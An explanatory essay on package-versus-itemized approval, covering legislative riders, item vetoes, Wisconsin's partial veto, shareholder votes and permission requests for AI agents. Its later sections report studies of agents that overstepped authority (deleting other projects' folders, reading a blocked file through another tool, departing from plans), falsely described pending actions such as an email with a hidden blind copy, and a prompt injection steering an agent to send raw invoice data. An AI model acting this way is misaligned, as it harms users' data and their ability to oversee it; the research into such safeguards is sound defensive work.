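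Legislators can bargain, and Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, is less worried about their trades than about riders. In a trade, or *logroll*, two minorities combine their proposals to form a majority, as voters 1 and 2 do in the table. Both give something up to get something they want more, whereas a rider's sponsor need not offer the rider's opponents anything.

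### How judges apply the rule

Hasen and Matsusaka examined more than 700 votes by state appellate judges in over 150 single-subject cases, from five states between 1997 and 2006. They used each judge's party to infer whether the judge would favor an initiative's policy. In states that enforced the single-subject rule aggressively, judges voted to uphold 83 percent of the initiatives they probably agreed with and 42 percent of those they probably disagreed with. In states that enforced it with restraint, party made little difference to how judges voted.

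According to *Judges' political preferences seem to explain voting in single subject cases* (2011), the pattern remained after adjusting for the type of court and the time until a judge's next election. The bias need not be deliberate. Hasen and Matsusaka suggest in *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011) that partisan decisions emerge when judges have no neutral principle to guide them.

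Five states are too few to show that strict enforcement itself causes partisan voting, since those states may differ in other ways. But a gap of 41 percentage points is hard to reconcile with a neutral standard. Hasen and Matsusaka conclude that courts should apply the rule leniently and let voters judge the packages. Cooter and Gilbert reply that the evidence counts against the older tests, which are more subjective than their own. The study can't show whether their test would do better, because the judges studied were not using it.

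### Item vetoes

In the example with items A and B, an item veto would let the approver strike B and keep A. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional* (1998), the Line Item Veto Act of 1996 gave US presidents a limited power of this kind. After signing the whole bill, the president had five days, not counting Sundays, to cancel an amount of discretionary spending, a new item of direct spending (which does not depend on the annual spending bills) or a tax benefit for a limited group.

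The president had to determine that a cancellation would reduce the deficit without impairing essential government functions or harming the national interest. The cancellation took effect as soon as Congress received his message, and Congress could reverse it only by enacting another law. He could not cancel a rider that involved no money, so he could not have cancelled a ban on state AI laws like the one the House passed in 2025.

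In August 1997 President Clinton canceled a single provision of a 536-page law. The provision would have settled a dispute over New York's Medicaid funding in the state's favor, and New York estimated that up to $2.6 billion was at stake. In another law, he canceled a tax deferral for owners who sold food-processing companies to farmers' cooperatives. New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers were among those who sued.

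In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act 6–3. The Court held that the president had in effect repealed parts of two laws on his own, leaving a text that neither chamber had voted on, and that the Constitution doesn't allow such a text to become law. Justice Scalia, dissenting on this point, saw no real difference between canceling an item and the old practice of letting presidents decide whether to spend a sum. The majority took no position on whether the item veto was good policy. The government then treated every cancellation under the act as void, including those nobody had challenged.

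The majority's concern also matters where an item veto is legal. In Hasen and Matsusaka's example, an executive who struck project B from the package would leave project A in force, although A alone would have lost 2–1. Voter 2 would have accepted A and received nothing in return. Legislators who expect this have less reason to compromise.

Most governors have an item veto, and *The Other Six* examines those who do not. The evidence that this power holds down spending, as supporters have often promised, is weak. In *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, Holtz-Eakin (1988) found that it did not change state budgets in the long run, but that governors with a political incentive to use it changed spending and revenue substantially in the short run. Three decades later, in *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto*, McCormack and Reingewertz accounted for party control and the legislature's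 ability to override a veto, and found that the item veto had very little, if any, influence on state budgets.

Legislatures can weaken an item veto by writing larger items. If one line of a budget provides $10 million for a hospital and a stadium, a governor who wants only the hospital has to accept or strike both. This tactic works less well against an *item-reduction veto*, which lets the governor lower the figure. The Independent Institute's *How States Can Control Their Spending* reports that Mitchell and Tuszynski, in a 2012 review, considered the item-reduction veto one of two clearly effective ways to restrain state spending.

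Total spending is a poor measure of how well an item veto works against riders. A governor can threaten to strike a legislator's favorite project unless the legislature funds one of the governor's own. The contents of the budget then change while the total stays the same or rises.

### Wisconsin's 400-year veto

An item veto becomes much more powerful if the governor can delete pieces smaller than an item. Since 1930, Wisconsin's constitution has let governors approve spending bills "in whole or in part". The State Democracy Research Initiative's *LeMieux v. Evers* describes this partial veto as a measure against vote trading and notes that no other state has interpreted such a power as broadly.

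In 2023 Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, proposed raising the limit on school districts' revenue per pupil by $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, followed by increases tied to inflation. The Republican legislature allowed $325 in each of the two years and no automatic increases after that.

The Wisconsin legislature's 2023 budget bill raised the limit on school districts' revenue per pupil for "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Governor Tony Evers used his partial veto to delete words and digits until only "2023–2425" remained, which turned two annual increases into 402. Together they would raise the limit by more than $130,000 per pupil. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to vote, and Evers's version became law.

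Evers and the legislature had in effect switched roles. He now chose the text, and legislators could only accept it or override it with a two-thirds majority. He also had many texts to choose from, because a governor who can keep or strike each word in a 20-word sentence can produce more than a million versions. Most are nonsense, but he needs only one that he prefers to the original.

Two taxpayers sued, and the state supreme court upheld the veto 4–3 in April 2025. *Lemieux v. Evers* (Karofsky, 2025) applied four tests from earlier cases. The remaining text must be a complete and workable law, the bill must contain an appropriation, and the new version must be related to the original. Under the fourth test, a governor may strike words and numbers but may not strike letters to make a new word or combine parts of different sentences to make a new sentence.

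The taxpayers argued that the ban on making new words should also cover new numbers. The court disagreed because digits are not letters. The taxpayers also argued that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years. The four justices in the majority rejected this, though not all for the same reasons.

The taxpayers' case was difficult because they had not asked the court to overrule its earlier decisions. In the 1970s the court had upheld a veto that made optional referendums on local tax increases mandatory, and another that turned a taxpayer's option to give $1 to a campaign fund into a power to make the state give it. Republican governors have used the same technique. Scott Walker extended a one-year moratorium on certain school referendums to 1,000 years (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). Justice Brian Hagedorn argued in dissent that the court should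 abandon these precedents because a power to reject proposals does not include a power to write new laws.

A second case that year gave the legislature some protection from the partial veto. The legislature had set aside money for a literacy program in the budget, then created the program's accounts in a separate bill that appropriated $0. Evers partially vetoed the second bill, and the court ruled unanimously that he could not, because that bill set aside no money. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*, concludes that the legislature can shield a new program from the partial veto by funding it in another bill. The governor must then accept or reject the whole bill that creates the program, so its provisions stay bundled, which the partial veto was supposed to prevent.

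In November 2026, Wisconsin voters approved a constitutional amendment that prevents governors from using the partial veto to create or increase taxes or fees. The amendment had 51 percent of the vote in the early count that Redman reported. Governors can still delete individual words and digits for other purposes, so something like Walker's 1,000-year moratorium would presumably still be possible. A proposal that legislators circulated in 2025 would limit governors to striking whole sections or reducing appropriations.

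### Separate votes for shareholders

Shareholders in large companies mostly vote by proxy, on a ballot that management writes. Management could therefore tie a change that shareholders dislike to one they want. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted two rules against this (Thomas, 2015, *Are Companies Impermissibly Bundling Proposals for Shareholder Votes?*). The rules, as quoted by JD Supra, require the ballot to "identify clearly and impartially each separate matter" and let shareholders vote for or against each one, or abstain.

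The SEC can object to a ballot, and shareholders can go to court before the vote. The hedge fund Greenlight Capital sued in 2013, after Apple asked shareholders to approve several changes to its articles of incorporation in a single vote. Greenlight supported a change that would make it easier to require directors to win a majority, but opposed one that would end the board's power to issue preferred stock without a shareholder vote, because it wanted Apple to issue such stock.

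In *Greenlight v. Apple*, a federal judge blocked the vote on a bundled proposal after finding that it probably broke the SEC's rules. Apple withdrew the proposal and offered the changes separately a year later. Shareholders approved all of them, including the one Greenlight had opposed. The separate votes showed that this change did not need the package to pass, which a single vote on everything could not have shown.

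In *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice*, Cox, Ferri and colleagues (2016) examined more than 1,300 management proposals to find out how common bundling remained. They used four definitions of impermissible bundling, which differed in what counted as a separate matter, and found rates from 6.2 to 28.8 percent, or about 80 to 375 proposals. They concluded that bundling was far more common than earlier studies had suggested.

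These are the researchers' classifications, not violations established in court, and they don't show how many of the items would have failed in separate votes. Cox and colleagues thought the SEC had weakened its own rules through lenient guidance, and recommended that it withdraw some issued in 2004. They also found that proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote, had no well-defined method for discouraging bundling.

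The SEC kept both rules when it revised its requirements for proxy ballots in 2021. Its staff had allowed an exception in 2014 for matters that are "inextricably intertwined", such as a cut in the dividend on preferred stock in exchange for a later maturity date. The exception resembles Cooter and Gilbert's test, except that the staff look at the terms of the deal rather than at shareholders' preferences.

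A company can also obey the rules and still tie items together by making one conditional on another. The rules require separate votes on such items but don't forbid the condition. Suppose item A takes effect only if item B also passes. A shareholder who values A at +5 and B at −3 can vote against B, but if her vote defeats it, she loses A as well. She again has to choose between 2 if both pass and 0 if neither does. With separate boxes, shareholders can at least see the condition.

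### Who decides where one item ends

All three devices require someone to decide what counts as one item, and that person can often decide whether the protection works:

| | Single-subject rule | Item veto | Separate shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | What the proposer may combine | What one approver may strike | What each voter may refuse |
| Who divides the proposal | The proposer, then a judge if someone sues | Usually the legislature; in Wisconsin, largely the governor | Management, subject to the SEC and the courts |
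| Common way around it | Choose a broad subject | Write larger items or put the money in another bill | Make one item conditional on another |

Laws that require separate decisions protect different people. The law that ended the 2025 shutdown included a clause about senators' phone records. Under a single-subject rule, someone would have had to sue over that clause after the law took effect, and a judge who voided the whole law might have cut off the government's funding again.

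An item veto would have left the decision to President Trump, who might well have kept the clause, since his staff had known about it in advance. A separate vote would have let House members decide, and they could probably have defeated the clause unless the Senate had made the funding conditional on it.

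## When separate decisions do worse than a package

Under *itemized approval*, the approver accepts or refuses each item of a proposal separately. This stops a proposer from using a popular item to get an unpopular one approved. But separate decisions work badly when the value of one item depends on another, when the parties could have traded concessions, or when there are more requests than anyone can read.

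### Items that depend on each other

Suppose a town votes separately on a pool, a library and a park. Each of three voters wants two of the projects. All three think building everything would be the worst result, because it would bankrupt the town.

| | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

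Every project passes, so the town gets the combination that every voter ranks last. The three projects would have lost 3–0 if voted on as a package.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that when people vote on each item separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. This can't happen with two yes-or-no items. If each item gets a majority, more voters must have said yes to both than no to both, so the winning combination can't come last. With four items, the result can be the exact opposite of the most common ballot. In one example from the paper, 3 of 11 voters reject all four items, and the other eight each accept three, with a different pair rejecting each item. Every item passes 6–5, although nobody voted for all four.

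In 1990, about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County faced 28 propositions on the California ballot. Brams and colleagues found that none of them had voted for the winning side on every proposition. This is less alarming than it sounds because there are about 268 million ways to vote on 28 propositions, and more than 99 percent of them were certain to get no votes.

A combination that nobody chose may also be a good compromise. Brams and colleagues prove that, for three items, separate votes select the combination that matches the most individual votes across all ballots. Building all three projects matches each voter's ballot on two of the three. If the voters valued each project equally and independently of the others, no other combination would serve them better as a group. The harm in the example comes from the risk of bankruptcy, which voters can't express by voting yes or no on each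 project separately.

*A problem with referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that when preferences depend on each other in this way, separate majority votes can select an outcome that every voter ranks last. Such dependence may be common when ballots involve spending. In the model in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011), concern about the total cost makes preferences depend on each other in all but the most extreme cases. A voter's best answer on the park then depends on whether the pool and the library pass, which she doesn't know when she votes.

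Voting on one project at a time would help here. Once the pool and the library had passed, all three voters would reject the park. But whoever sets the order decides which project the town goes without. Lacy and Niou find that sequential votes prevent outcomes that everyone ranks last, but other bad combinations can still win. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that when voters act strategically, changing the order cannot completely prevent such paradoxes.

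A single approver can also end up with a bad combination if requests reach her one at a time. Suppose an AI agent is updating a customer list and asks first to delete the old copy, then to write the new one.

| | New list approved | New list refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion approved** | Updated list | No list |
| **Deletion refused** | Both lists | Old list |

The user approves the deletion, then notices errors in the new list and refuses to let the agent write it. Each answer was reasonable when she gave it, but she would have been better off approving both requests or refusing both.

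If the agent had to write the new list before deleting the old one, her refusal would have left her with the old list. The software could also allow the deletion only if the new list is in place. Management can use such a condition in shareholder votes to tie an unwanted item to a wanted one, but here it would protect the user.

### Trades that need a package

The approver who valued item A at +5 and item B at −3 did better with separate decisions, but only because the proposer would have offered A anyway. Suppose instead that A is worth −1 to him and B is worth +6. The package would leave her 2 better off and him 5 better off. If she could decide on each item separately, she would accept A and refuse B, leaving him 1 worse off. He foresees this and proposes nothing, so neither gains.

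Groups can lose trades in the same way. Suppose each of three legislators has two projects. A project is worth 5 to its sponsor and harms the other two legislators, so it fails 2–1 in a separate vote. Each pair of legislators could agree to pass one project from each partner. The result depends on how much a project harms the others:

| | Harm of 1 to each | Harm of 3 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner's gain from a trade | 4 | 2 |
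| The outsider's loss from a trade | 2 | 6 |
| Each legislator's total after all three trades | +6 | −2 |

If the harm is 1, the partners in a trade gain 8 in total and the outsider loses 2. If the harm is 3, the partners gain 4 and the outsider loses 6. Each pair still has a reason to trade, but after all three trades everyone is worse off than if nobody had traded. A legislator who refused to trade would still lose 6 from the trade between the other two. Riker and Brams described this problem in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973).

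Separate votes make both kinds of trade harder to enforce. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) describes a way to capture much of the gain from trade without combining items in one vote. Suppose two departments share a budget and disagree about every purchase. Each department values getting its way on a purchase at either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and only that department knows which. If a manager asks about one purchase at a time and sides with the department that claims to care more, both will always claim 3. The manager then has to toss a coin, so each department expects to gain 1 per purchase.

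Suppose the manager considers 100 purchases together and lets each department claim 3 for exactly 50 of them. A department that exaggerates about one purchase has one fewer claim to use on a purchase that matters more. Each department therefore does best by being as honest as its quota allows, and its expected gain rises to about 1.25 per purchase. The number of purchases that matter to a department will rarely be exactly 50, so it will have to misstate about 4 of the 100 on average. With 10,000 purchases, it would have to misstate only about 0.4 percent.

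Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this kind of rule comes close to the best possible outcome when there are enough similar, independent decisions. But the manager has to know roughly how often a purchase matters, and a department with an unusually important year gets no extra claims.

### When there are too many requests to read

An agent that asks before every action may make hundreds of requests in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that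 file contains.

These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also can't show that the 80 users would have refused the harmful action if the agent had asked.

Surveys suggest that many people read requests carelessly. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents. Only 3 said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

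Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

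The larger survey gives a better estimate of how many people read requests. Li and colleagues' figure comes from only 16 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 46 percent. Both studies relied on self-reports, which probably make people look more careful than they are.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 percent of its requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove inattention. An experiment by Yan, which they also describe, is more direct evidence. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped the agent's authority.

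### How often to ask

Asking users less often saves their attention, but an early mistake can then spoil all the work that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked the final result, searched back through the steps for the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected time for this whole process.

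A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 12 steps and a check takes 10 seconds. If a check reveals a mistake, finding and fixing it takes 20 seconds for every step since the last check, and the corrected work is always right. The expected time depends on how reliable the agent is:

| When the user checks | Each step is 95% reliable | Each step is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 132 seconds | 122 seconds |
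| After every 3 steps | 74 seconds | 47 seconds |
| After every 6 steps | 84 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Only at the end | 120 seconds | 37 seconds |

The more reliable the agent, the less often the user should check.

Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that made planned errors. Scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The experiment didn't include a check after every step, so it measured the harm of asking too rarely but not of asking too often.

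The model also counts only time and assumes that the user can correct every mistake. A step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, may need approval in advance even if the agent is very reliable.

### Approving a whole plan

A user who approves a whole plan can see that deleting the old customer list and writing the new one belong together, but is again deciding on a package.

If she dislikes only one step, she could strike it out, but the agent then needs to know what she objected to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an entire approach. Otherwise, an agent may take a refusal too narrowly and reach the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that could not read a file with one tool and so read it with another.

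Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often depart from their plans. The user can avoid this problem by reviewing the finished work before it takes effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. At the end of the session, the user sees a summary and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them pending.

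YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted files. It also showed the agent what each command had changed, and in 8 tasks the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent accepted the damage as normal. One script copied a source folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the job. The user could still have rejected those changes, but the test involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed.

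### Grouping requests by risk

An approver can also decide separately on the items that could do serious harm and combine the rest. If she combines 20 items and can lose at most 0.1 on each, she can't lose more than 2 in total, however the proposer chose them.

Many practitioners already sort requests this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1 percent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 76.6 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The type of action is a rough guide to risk, though, because an agent that only reads a password file can still do lasting harm.

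The proposer shouldn't sort the items, because whoever sorts them can hide a dangerous one among the harmless ones. Even an independent sorter may look for the wrong kind of risk. In Claude Code's automatic mode, an AI model decides which actions are safe enough to go ahead without asking the user. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions, containing 1,435 actions, through this mode. By their definition, 291 of the actions went beyond what the user had previously authorized, and the mode stopped 6 of those 291.

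In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The automatic mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so it allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation. This was not quite a failure of the automatic mode, because only someone who knew what the user had authorized could have seen the problem.

### Permissions with stated limits

Li and colleagues' system, ConLeash, lets the user attach limits to a lasting permission. Suppose an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices. The user can allow searches of a single file or of the whole folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home directory, ConLeash asks for permission again. It lets an action go ahead without a new request only if an earlier permission covers where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it.

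ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that exceeded earlier permissions. An "Always Allow" permission for a whole tool caught none, since it covers anything the tool can do. The comparison favors ConLeash because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's definition of a limit to decide which actions counted.

In their experiment, the same 16 people granted a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions when it came with limits and in 13.3 percent when it covered a whole tool. Earlier permissions then let 41.9 percent of the agents' actions go ahead without a new request. The experiment shows that people will use limits, but it does not show that they choose good ones.

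Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt, because rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did. When participants could set such rules, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. It may be easier to choose a limit when a concrete request arrives, as ConLeash's users did, but neither experiment compared the two approaches.

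Limits also tend to loosen over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in use, 16 of which let users set boundaries. It found that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access and that the systems had no principled way to narrow it again. An expiry date would help, but ConLeash can't yet express a limit such as "allow for today".

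### Menus

A menu can leave out combinations that make no sense. An agent that offered to replace the customer list, keep both versions or change nothing would never leave the user without a list. Brams and colleagues discuss a similar remedy for elections, which is to let voters choose among whole combinations. This approach is practical only for a few related items, since even three yes-or-no choices allow eight combinations.

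A proposer who can choose between a single offer and a menu will offer a menu only if it helps him. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, the default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and he doesn't know the approver's ideal. If he planned to offer only 0.6, he can't lose by offering everything from 0.6 to 1 instead, because an approver who would have accepted 0.6 will still choose at least that much, and she may choose more.

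Adding options below 0.6 is riskier. They would win over some approvers who would otherwise refuse, but let others settle for less. Suppose the approver's ideal lies between 0 and 1, and its probability density falls in a straight line from 2 at 0 to nothing at 1. If the proposer cares only about the average outcome, his best single offer is 2/3, which the approver refuses more than half the time. He does better by letting her choose anything from 0 to 1:

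| What the proposer offers | Average outcome | Approver's average distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Only 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Kartik and colleagues consider menus that run from some minimum up to the proposer's ideal. They find that the best such menu is wider if the proposer is more risk-averse. It is narrower if the approver is more likely to share the proposer's goals, because the proposer then has less reason to fear a refusal. In most research on delegation, by contrast, people get more freedom when they share the delegator's goals.

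In this model the approver understands every option. If she often can't tell what the options are worth, a short menu may make her refuse more often, as in the cherry-picking model.

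## Approvals tied to the exact action

When someone in the European Union approves an online bank transfer, the approval usually covers only that transfer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's approval then produces a code specific to that amount and payee, which becomes invalid if either changes. The regulation calls this *dynamic linking*.

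The bank must not accept a code more than once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering. The bank can largely choose how to do this. For example, the European Banking Authority has explained that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

A payer can also approve several payments at once. The code must then match the total and the payees, but the clause on batches doesn't require it to match the amount each payee gets. If the code depended only on the total and the payees, a code for paying a landlord €900 and a plumber €100 would also work with the two amounts swapped. The regulation's general duty to protect amounts may rule out such a swap.

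### What you see is what you sign

Dynamic linking relies on two protections that also apply to AI agents. *Effect binding* is a technical guarantee that an approval is valid only for the exact action the approver saw. *Trusted rendering* means the software displaying a pending action reads the action itself rather than relying on the proposer's description. Security engineers summarize the goal as "what you see is what you sign".

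People can approve the wrong action when the display is false, as happened in a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025. Bybit employees were using a web page from an outside company, Safe{Wallet}, to give the several signatures needed for what looked like a routine transfer out of an offline wallet. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, attackers had altered the page so that it displayed a legitimate transaction while the employees signed a different one. The employees did not check the full details on the separate hardware device used for signing. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

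The binding held because the employees had signed the transaction that ran, but the altered page had shown them a different one. Requiring several signatures added little protection because the signers relied on the same page. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no weakness in the wallet's underlying code, and that making transactions easier to verify was a challenge for the whole industry.

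Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that the employees could have simulated the transaction before signing it, or examined the raw transaction instead of the web page. Either check would have given them a second view of the transfer. It also suggests a delay on large withdrawals, which would have given Bybit time to notice the problem and freeze the funds.

### An email with one recipient too many

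Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that applies both protections to approvals of AI agents' actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss. The agent's description of the pending email names only the boss, but the email also has a blind-copy recipient whom the user never mentioned.

The system, called ASU, handles the email as follows:

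1. The agent cannot send email directly. It submits the request to a *gateway*, a program on another machine that controls access to the mail server.
2. The gateway puts the request into a standard form that includes every recipient, the subject and the text. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a *digest* of the standard form, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter of an address would produce a different digest.
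4. The gateway stores the request and draws a card from it, which the user opens on her phone. The title names both recipients, and a note points out that there are two. The agent's explanation appears separately, in a box marked as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, her phone signs a message that includes the digest.
6. The gateway carries out the stored request once. If the agent has meanwhile submitted a changed version, the digests differ and the gateway sends nothing.

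Trusted rendering protects the user at step 4, where she can see the extra address and refuse. If the agent had instead asked permission to email only the boss and added the blind copy after she approved, effect binding would have protected her at step 6, because her approval would not have covered the new email.

The standard form must give identical actions the same digest, even if a program lists the subject before the recipient instead of after. Two different actions must also never produce the same card, so the gateway shows the type of each value, makes invisible characters visible and rejects any field it doesn't recognize.

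An approval can bind only what the standard form records. If the form recorded an attachment's name but not its contents, someone could replace the file after the approval without changing the digest.

The user also still has to trust the page that shows her the card. Her phone signs the digest but can't show her on its own which action the digest represents. If someone altered the gateway's page, as the attackers altered Safe{Wallet}'s, she could again sign something she had not seen.

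Kodathala and colleagues used an automated proof tool to verify that, in a model of ASU, no action that needs approval can run without the user's approval. The proof assumes that the user bases her decision on the card rather than the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register a phone in her name, and that the page shows the right card. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, the tool found a way for an unapproved action to run.

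Many existing tools don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages that developers use to build or run agents, and could test binding in eight of the approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed another program to change the action after approval. They tested the mechanisms as documented, so a careful developer could close some of these gaps.

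### AI models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers, a job that an AI model already does in Claude Code's automatic mode. Each model judged 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. It saw each request once with only the agent's description, once as a card with the agent's explanation, and once as a card without the explanation. The models also knew what the user had asked for.

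| | Agent's description | Card with the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model did better with the card. All 15 approved the email with the blind copy when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

Many of the descriptions contained nothing suspicious, so the 30 percent figure doesn't mean the models judged them badly. In one case, a bad request and a harmless one had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. Working from the description alone, the models caught 96 percent of requests involving lookalike web addresses because the description repeated the suspicious address, but even a better model could not have caught a recipient that the description left out.

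Even with the card, the models refused only 88 percent of the requests in which the agent had replaced one visible value with another, because some of the new values looked plausible. A card can show an approver what an action will do, but she needs to know what she wanted to notice a plausible substitution.

Of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 resulted from a flaw in the experiment. The researchers had replaced the text of each message with a placeholder, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description, and the model refused because of the placeholder. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. A real card would contain real text, but more detail gives any approver more to object to.

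The agent's explanation did little harm when the models also had the card. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

Kodathala and colleagues did not test any people. They simulated human approvers instead and had to assume how often people overlook things. One set of simulations used agents that falsely described a harmful action as the one the user had asked for:

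| What the approver saw | Compares everything with the task | Believes the agent's text when it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 54% of harmful actions succeeded | 54% |
| Card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The first approver is better than any real person, and the 3 percent that got past it were actions the gateway allowed without requesting approval. The second approver gained nothing from the card until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. Real people probably fall between the two, but the simulations can't show where.

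Another simulation tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, the two details that European payment rules require. An approver who read the main details but sometimes missed a change let through 20 percent of harmful actions with this card and 6 percent with the full card. The payee and amount cover most of what matters about a bank transfer, but they leave out an email's subject, text and any extra recipients.

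Using a phone instead of a trusted display on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. This was almost inevitable, because none of the experiments involved tampering with that display. The phone should matter when an attacker controls the computer, or when someone later needs proof of who approved an action.

### How a payment protocol records consent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, mainly to provide proof of consent when AI agents make purchases. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, began work on common rules for such purchases, starting from AP2 and a similar design by Mastercard.

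AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records consent in two signed documents called *mandates*. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The merchant first signs the final list of items and prices. Both mandates include a digest of that list, so neither matches a different purchase.

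The shopping agent drafts the mandates, but it can't obtain the user's consent through its own chat. The user must approve them on a *trusted surface*, a display that runs on ordinary, predictable code rather than a language model. The merchant and the payment processor then issue receipts that refer to the mandates. If the user later disputes the purchase, the parties can compare the mandates and receipts. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a wider standard for online shopping, requires a standard form for the data because someone may need to verify a mandate months later.

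A user can also approve a purchase before the agent has found it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats back what it expects to buy, and the user signs a mandate with the limits. Once the agent finds tickets, it signs a final mandate with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the user's limits. Software can easily check the price, but it is harder to decide whether the seats are near enough to the stage. A merchant who is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm.

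Kodathala and colleagues tried to get AP2's reference software to accept payments that differed from what the user had approved, and it rejected every attempt that targeted the binding. But a sample card showed a name the merchant had chosen, while the mandate relied on the merchant's identification number, so two different payees could look the same to the user. A spending limit across several purchases also worked only if the developer's software kept a running total. The researchers attributed both problems to the sample code and its integration, not to the mandates.

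Card companies want access to similar records. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for payment cards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorized an agent to do.

An exact record of an action doesn't by itself let the user approve its parts separately. If the agent adds an extended warranty to a purchase, an accurate display will show the warranty, but the user may still have to accept or refuse both together.

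### When an accurate request still misleads

An exact display of one action can still leave out a fact that matters, as the "python3 setup.py" request did.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied cases in which the missing fact lies in an earlier step. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

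The request is accurate. The user has allowed emails to the auditor, and the file name looks normal. She could find the problem by opening the attachment, but the request gives her no reason to.

The researchers tested four ways of displaying such requests with 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half of the requests were unsafe, and in two thirds of those, people could see the problem only by considering earlier steps.

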